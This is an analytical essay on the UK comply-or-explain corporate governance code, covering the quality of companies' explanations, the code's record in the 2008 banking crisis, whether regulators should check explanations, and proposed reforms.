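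Sanderson and colleagues attribute most of the pressure to the media, the public and government, and think some companies misunderstand what institutional investors want. If boards are misreading their shareholders, investors could correct them by saying publicly that they welcome well-argued deviations. If Kershaw is right about the incentives, such statements would change little, because objecting would still take less effort than reading the explanations. Neither work settles the question, since Kershaw relies mainly on reasoning and a prominent example, and Sanderson and colleagues' 48 interviews were with companies rather than investors.

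### Can a voluntary code become too strict?

Kershaw argues that comply-or-explain has produced a code in Britain that gives too much weight to holding managers to account and too little to letting boards run the business well. The usual fear is the opposite, that market participants who write their own rules will go easy on themselves.

The argument is that a code's drafters can ask for more than a legislator could, and so can respond more readily to public anger after a scandal. This does no harm if companies really can opt out. But if investors treat a provision as binding, it becomes mandatory even though nobody designed it to be. The drafters are unlikely to notice, because they can read high compliance as approval of their work.

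Kershaw's main evidence is the definition of an independent director. In 2015 both the British code and the rules of the New York Stock Exchange called for independent directors to make up half the board. The British code made former employees wait five years to count as independent, while New York made them wait three. The code also presumed that directors lost their independence after nine years' service or if they received performance-related pay, and New York had no such limits. A stricter definition means that fewer people who know the industry can qualify.

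Kershaw considers two other explanations, that institutional investors captured the drafting and that British company law has always favoured shareholders. He doubts the first because leading figures in the reforms came from business, and thinks the second can't be the main cause because Britain had no such provisions before the 1990s. The comparison shows that delegating rules to the market need not make them lax. To show that the rules are too strict, one would also need evidence that British boards lack expertise because of them, which Kershaw concedes is very difficult or even impossible to establish.

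### What makes an explanation good?

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, went beyond the distinction between specific and general explanations and proposed seven marks of quality:

- **Location:** readers can find the explanation easily, ideally at the start of the governance report.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the company identifies the provision by number and gives its own reason.
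- **Originality:** the company has not copied another company's wording.
- **Length:** the explanation runs to about 100 to 199 words.
- **Complexity:** the language is readable and makes clear who took the decision.
- **Specificity:** the reason depends on the company's own circumstances.
- **Attestation:** the auditor raises no concern.

Shrives and Brennan applied these tests to FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The share of companies with at least one deviation fell from 75% to 47%. The 2004/5 figure is much higher than the 44% in Arcot and colleagues' final year, mainly because Shrives and Brennan covered the whole code and used a new, more demanding edition.

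Explanations improved in form but not in content. Their average length rose from 74 to 87 words, and the share of companies that identified the provision and gave their own reason rose from under 40% to about 60%. But the share that failed to give specific explanations also rose, from 55% in 2004/5 to 60% in 2011/12, with the increase concentrated among companies outside the FTSE 100. Almost all the explanations were difficult or very difficult to read. Plagiarism software found little copying between companies that combined the roles of chairman and chief executive, in contrast to the identical passages in Slovenia. Most of the overlapping text matched the code's wording or the company's own reports.

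No auditor raised a concern in either year. Auditors had to check only nine provisions, and only whether the company disclosed a departure, so the lack of concerns is not evidence about the reasons companies gave. Several audit reports referred to an out-of-date edition of the code, so the auditors may not have checked carefully.

Some of the seven marks are much better evidence of quality than others. Shrives and Brennan admit that their length bands are somewhat arbitrary, and a company can write 150 clear and original words without justifying anything. Specificity matters most because it gives shareholders something to check. To encourage it, Shrives and Brennan suggest that companies list each deviation in a table with the provision, the reason, how the alternative still ensures good governance, and whether the company intends to comply later.

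### Where Britain stands now

The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, reports that 39 of 100 sampled companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure, and annual reviews of the board's performance.

| Reports reviewed | Companies | At least one deviation | Source |
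|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 to June 2004 | Non-financial FTSE 350, eight provisions | 44% | Arcot and colleagues |
| 2004/5 | FTSE 350, whole code | 75% | Shrives and Brennan |
| 2011/12 | FTSE 350, whole code | 47% | Shrives and Brennan |
| FRC review of 2025 | Sample of 100, 2018 code | 25% | FRC |
| FRC review of 2026 | Sample of 100, 2024 code | 39% | FRC |

The increase may not mean that companies have become more willing to deviate. The 2026 review was the first to cover the 2024 code. It was also the first to assess smaller companies separately, and they deviated slightly more often. Even if both samples were random, the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percentage points. The FRC's guidance favouring well-explained deviations came out in March 2026, in the middle of the reporting season, so it can't have influenced all of these reports.

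Some declarations of full compliance are also wrong. In its guidance to companies, the FRC says its reviewers found several that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from one or more provisions without disclosing it. In a count of disclosed departures, these companies look better than companies that disclose and explain one.

The regulator's view of the explanations has become less favourable. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons. A year later it called the overall quality inconsistent and in need of improvement, though it still found good examples in which companies set out the risks of their approach and what they were doing about them.

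Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said in 2026 that the quality of explanations mattered and the number of departures did not. Not all advisers agree. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton reported that 31% of companies in its own review did not fully comply, down from 35% in 2024. Its head of governance called the move towards full compliance "encouraging".

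## Did it fail in 2008, and should a regulator check the explanations?

British banks had been reporting against the code for years when the state had to rescue several of them in 2007 and 2008. Critics argued that boards had failed even where they followed the code, that shareholders had not restrained the banks, and that shareholders may have gained from risks whose costs fell on others.

In February 2009 the prime minister asked Sir David Walker, a former regulator and investment banker, to review how British banks were governed. Walker (2009) kept comply-or-explain and called the code "fit for purpose" in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*. The European Commission was less satisfied and published two green papers (consultation documents), one on financial institutions in 2010 and one on listed companies in general in 2011.

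### Boards that followed the code

Walker found major governance failures inside the banks, but blamed behaviour much more than organisation. He thought a board should hear a proposal from the executives, challenge it, decide, and then leave the executives to carry it out. Many boards seem to have skipped the challenge. A company can report that half its directors are independent without revealing whether they ever argued with the chief executive.

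Walker also doubted that the code's test of independence suited banks, because it can rule out a former executive or long-serving director who understands the bank's risks better than anyone else on the board. A bank that wants to keep such a person has to add more independent directors to meet the code's balance. Bank boards were already large, with a median of 16 members in 2007/08, compared with an average of 10 across the FTSE 100. As part of his remedy for boards that had complied and failed, Walker therefore told banks to feel free to depart from the provision and explain why.

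He observed that banks in the same market and under the same regulation had fared very differently, and concluded that the way their boards ran them must have mattered. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the code, since the banks that survived also reported against the code.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. They attribute this to these boards raising more new equity, which moved wealth from existing shareholders to lenders. If they are right, the poor returns are not strong evidence against codes that recommend independent boards.

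For example, a bank might owe £100 billion and have assets that will turn out to be worth either £90 billion or £110 billion, with equal odds. Shareholders get nothing in the bad case and £10 billion in the good one, so their stake is worth £5 billion on average. If the bank sells £5 billion of new shares, its assets will be worth £95 billion or £115 billion, and all the shares together will be worth £7.5 billion on average. The new investors need shares worth the £5 billion they paid, which leaves the old shareholders with £2.5 billion. The lenders gain what the old shareholders lose, because in the bad case they recover £95 billion instead of £90 billion.

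A board that did this hurt its shareholders but made the bank safer. Poor returns at firms with independent boards are therefore weak evidence that the boards failed, unless boards are judged only by share price.

Defenders of comply-or-explain also reply that banks never depended on the code alone. Black (2010) points out in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, had always imposed governance requirements on banks that went well beyond the code. People needed the FSA's approval to take certain senior posts. Before the crisis, however, the FSA treated approval largely as paperwork and checked more carefully for criminal convictions, even for driving offences, than for competence.

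Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed in 2008 under stricter American governance rules, which included a New York Stock Exchange requirement that listed companies have a majority of independent directors. Walker saw no board composition on either side of the Atlantic that had consistently done better. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2010 green paper, which put part of the blame on governance principles not being binding. Making the provisions compulsory would probably not have saved the banks, though this does not show that the provisions did any good.

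### Shareholders who did not restrain the banks

The evidence for this charge is stronger. According to Walker, institutional investors widely went along with banks' heavy borrowing before the crisis. Even the big fund managers were slow to act on problems they had identified, and their few attempts to engage with banks had little effect. Votes against the banks' resolutions rarely exceeded 10%. Walker accepted that investors could not have prevented the crisis, but thought they would have dealt better with weak boards through more vigorous scrutiny.

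He listed several reasons for their caution besides free-riding. A public row might embarrass the fund manager or push down the price of shares its clients owned. A fund that voted against a board risked losing access to the company. Investors who acted together could fall under the concert party rules, which treat cooperating shareholders as a single bidder in a takeover.

Some fund managers sold their bank shares before the crisis or early in it. Selling served their clients well but changed little at the banks, because the buyers might be no more willing to intervene.

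Walker proposed a Stewardship Code for investors, which the FRC adopted in 2010. Fund managers would commit to monitoring and engaging with companies, or explain what they did instead. He was careful not to call engagement the only respectable way to manage money. The remedy for weak enforcement by investors was a second comply-or-explain code, which relied on the investors' clients to enforce it.

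There is also reason to doubt that stronger shareholders would have made the banks more careful. Erkens and colleagues found that firms with higher institutional ownership took more risk before the crisis, and that their shareholders lost more during it. Institutions may have bought into firms that were already riskier, so this does not prove that they encouraged the risk. But if large investors had restrained firms, one would expect the opposite pattern.

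### Risks that paid shareholders

Walker wrote that shareholders' tolerance of heavy borrowing was "not necessarily irrational". They receive all the gains when a bank does well, and when it fails they lose only what they invested. Lenders bear the remaining losses, or taxpayers do if the state steps in.

Suppose a bank has £4 billion of equity and £96 billion of debt, and is considering a strategy that has a 90% chance of earning £2 billion and a 10% chance of losing £24 billion. On average it loses £0.6 billion, so society would be better off without it. The shareholders see it differently:

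| | 90% chance | 10% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +£2bn | −£4bn | +£1.4bn |
| Lenders or taxpayers | 0 | −£20bn | −£2bn |
| Everyone | +£2bn | −£24bn | −£0.6bn |

Even if the board published this table in its annual report, well-informed shareholders acting in their own interest would vote for the strategy. This is the most fundamental of the three charges because neither better explanations nor more attentive investors would solve the problem. The Cadbury Committee wanted to make managers answerable to shareholders, but the conflict here is between shareholders and everybody else.

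Lenders could in principle protect themselves by charging a risky bank higher interest. They have less reason to do so if they expect the state to rescue it, and in the crisis taxpayers did take on what Walker called "effectively unlimited liability".

Walker argued that investors owe a duty of stewardship in return for limited liability. This moral appeal does not change shareholders' expected gain or loss from the bank's strategy, but a capital requirement would. If regulators made this bank hold £20 billion of equity, its shareholders would lose £0.2 billion on average from the same strategy and would have reason to oppose it. Walker also supported tougher capital rules, and treated better governance as an addition to them.

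The argument applies fully only to firms whose failure does great damage to outsiders. Walker contrasted banks with drug companies and retailers, where the losses fall mainly on shareholders and perhaps large creditors. The argument is a good reason not to rely on shareholders to keep banks safe, but a much weaker reason to abandon comply-or-explain for retailers.

### What went wrong with supervision

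British regulators had also failed, although a public regulator is the obvious alternative if shareholders cannot do the job. Before the crisis the FSA favoured principles-based regulation, which sets broad duties, such as treating customers fairly, and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. It also relied on banks' own systems for controlling risk, an approach known as meta-regulation.

Black describes how this broke down. The FSA checked that a bank had the right procedures and reporting lines, but did not think it should question the bank's business strategy. Many economists believed that markets corrected themselves, and politicians of all parties wanted light regulation so that London would not lose business. Banks' risk and compliance staff were relatively poorly paid and had little influence. The FSA's own system called for "close and continuous" monitoring of Northern Rock, the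 mortgage lender that failed in 2007. In practice, its supervisors were remote and checked on the lender only occasionally, so the FSA as a whole believed it was monitoring Northern Rock more closely than it was.

Black does not conclude that broad principles are bound to fail. The FSA had made firms that sold to ordinary customers prove that they met a set of outcomes and send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Detailed rules did no better in the crisis, and she writes of the various techniques that "All of them failed at least once." In a later article, *Paradoxes and failures*, Black found that regulators who used the newer methods could be out of touch or indulgent, and that they concentrated on systems an auditor could check, but she did not call for a return to adversarial command and control.

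A compliance statement is also a company's description of its own arrangements, so an official who only read such statements could repeat the FSA's mistake. Finding out more takes a lot of work. Between October 2008 and January 2010 the FSA interviewed 332 people for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25. A regulator can do this for large banks, but it could hardly do it for every listed company every year.

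### Should a public body judge the explanations?

Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, argues for public oversight. He points out that no British regulator assesses what companies tell their shareholders, and considers letting a public body decide whether companies actually comply with the provisions and whether their explanations for not complying are adequate.

The FRC opposed such proposals. It argued that companies would start writing for the regulator and seeking its approval, and that the regulator's judgement would replace the shareholders'.

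Whether the objection holds depends on what the public body would check. It could check only that a company has given a reason for each deviation, which is nearly clerical work. It could check that the reason is true and specific. If a company says its chief executive is chairing the board until the spring because the chairman has died, the body would confirm the death, the date and the search for a successor. Or it could judge whether the reason is good, which in this case means deciding whether the company should have appointed somebody else in the meantime.

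The FRC's objection is strongest against that last kind of check. Officials would have to make a business decision with less information than the board has. They would also have a reason to be strict, because the public would blame them for approving a deviation at a company that later collapsed, but not for insisting on the code. Companies would soon learn that compliance was safer, and the scheme would lose its flexibility.

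The objection that a regulator would displace shareholders' judgement is much weaker when the regulator checks only facts. Shareholders cannot properly judge a company's reason if it is false, so an official who exposes the falsehood helps them. The official could also catch companies that falsely declare full compliance with the code. The objection also has less force where shareholders were not reading the explanations anyway, as much of the British evidence suggests.

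In its 2011 green paper, the Commission took this middle course. It cited a 2009 study by the consultancy RiskMetrics, on which Keay also draws, in which companies had not adequately explained over 60% of their deviations. It asked whether monitoring bodies should check that explanations were informative and make companies complete them where necessary, without questioning the arrangements the companies had chosen. The FRC opposed even this limited role for monitoring bodies.

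### How far public checking goes now

The Commission settled for a non-binding recommendation in April 2014. It advises companies to explain how and why they departed from any provision of the code, and how they made that decision. They should also say when they expect to comply if the departure is temporary, and how any alternative measure serves the provision's purpose. The recommendation leaves monitoring to member states and the bodies responsible for the codes.

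In the Netherlands, a monitoring committee set up in 2004 studies how companies apply the code and reports on the market as a whole. It can embarrass companies collectively and propose changes to the code, but it does not rule on whether a particular company's reason is good enough.

Germany relies more on the courts. Since 2009 the Stock Corporation Act has required the management and supervisory boards to explain deviations as well as disclose them. That same year, in a case involving Deutsche Bank, the Federal Court of Justice held that a materially inaccurate declaration of compliance can be grounds for annulling a shareholder vote that approves the directors' conduct. A shareholder can therefore challenge a false declaration, but has to be willing to sue.

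| | Is there a reason? | Is it true and specific? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The FCA can enforce the duty | The FRC comments on samples | Shareholders decide |
| Netherlands | The committee monitors the market | The committee comments on overall quality | Shareholders decide |
| Germany | Statute requires one | Courts can act on inaccuracy if a shareholder sues | Shareholders decide |
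| EU recommendation | Companies should give one | States and code bodies should monitor | Shareholders decide |

None of these arrangements gives a public body the power Keay has in mind over listed companies in general. Banks came closest to an exception. Walker reported that the FSA checked only whether companies' disclosures existed, but that it intended to give more weight to their substance when supervising larger financial firms. A bank supervisor is better placed than most officials to judge that substance because it already knows the bank and has other powers over it.

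In Britain, the FRC reads companies' explanations and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine a company for a poor one. The FCA can fine or publicly censure a company that gives no reason for a deviation, though by Kershaw's account it had never done so as of 2015. Cheffins and Reddy describe a 2018 proposal from a government-commissioned review to replace the FRC with a regulator that would have clear statutory powers, but the FRC was still in place in 2026.

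### Abolish the code?

Cheffins and Reddy would instead scrap the British code. They think its early versions did some good, but that well-run companies would now do most of what it recommends without it. Much of the rest, they argue, repeats the law. For example, statute already requires companies to report their principal risks and gives shareholders votes on directors' pay.

Their best evidence comes from companies outside the code. In the mid-2000s, independent directors made up an average of 45% of the board at companies on AIM, London's lightly regulated market for smaller companies. By the late 2000s, most of these companies also separated the roles of chairman and chief executive. But the code still influenced them, because they dealt with the same investors and advisers as other British companies, and it had shaped what those people regarded as normal.

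Cheffins and Reddy weigh these modest benefits against the burden of reporting and of following provisions that do not suit a company. The code grew from 748 words in 1992 to 6,292 in 2014, before a revision cut it to 4,230 in 2018. They suggest that this burden may have contributed to the shrinking of the London stock market, which had just under 2,000 listed companies in the early 1990s and 1,124 in 2021. They are rightly cautious about this, because the number had already fallen from over 4,400 in 1963 before the code existed.

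Their argument about employees and other stakeholders is more persuasive. Theresa May promised in 2016 to put workers on company boards. Her government then asked the FRC to add a comply-or-explain provision that offered companies a choice of a director from the workforce, an employee panel or a non-executive director responsible for listening to staff. Ministers could say they had acted, while enforcement fell to shareholders, who may not want to enforce a provision that costs them money. This is a milder form of the problem with the banks, and it arises in ordinary companies too.

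In place of the code, Cheffins and Reddy would have the listing rules require companies to disclose facts that shareholders care about, such as directors' other commitments, their attendance at meetings, who sits on each committee and whether one person is both chairman and chief executive. They would also consider a law requiring every director to stand for election each year. A company could still combine the two top roles without being described as non-compliant.

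This would give investors facts instead of boilerplate, and companies would avoid being officially labelled non-compliant. Cheffins and Reddy accept that it would not end box-ticking, because proxy advisers would keep their own lists of good practice. It would also remove the duty to give reasons, so investors who learned that a company had combined the two roles might have to ask why. Policymakers have since done the opposite and extended the duty to report to more companies.

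### Or ask everyone to explain?

A gentler reform would replace "comply or explain" with "apply and explain". Every board would describe how it serves the purpose behind a recommendation, whether or not it follows the recommendation exactly. An article from the Institute of Directors, which represents British company directors, has urged this change. The Wates Principles, a governance code for large private companies in Britain, already work this way.

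Under "apply and explain", a company with an unusual arrangement would no longer stand out as the only one that had to explain itself. Contributors had complained to Walker that some shareholders treated the existing rule as "comply or else". He thought "apply and explain" would reduce the stigma and might one day become best practice, but he wanted investors to accept ordinary explanations first.

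The disadvantage of also requiring explanations from companies that follow a provision is the amount of writing. Cheffins and Reddy say the existing duty to describe how a company applies the code's principles is one reason reporting became so burdensome. Investors would also have many more explanations to read, most of them from companies with nothing unusual to report.
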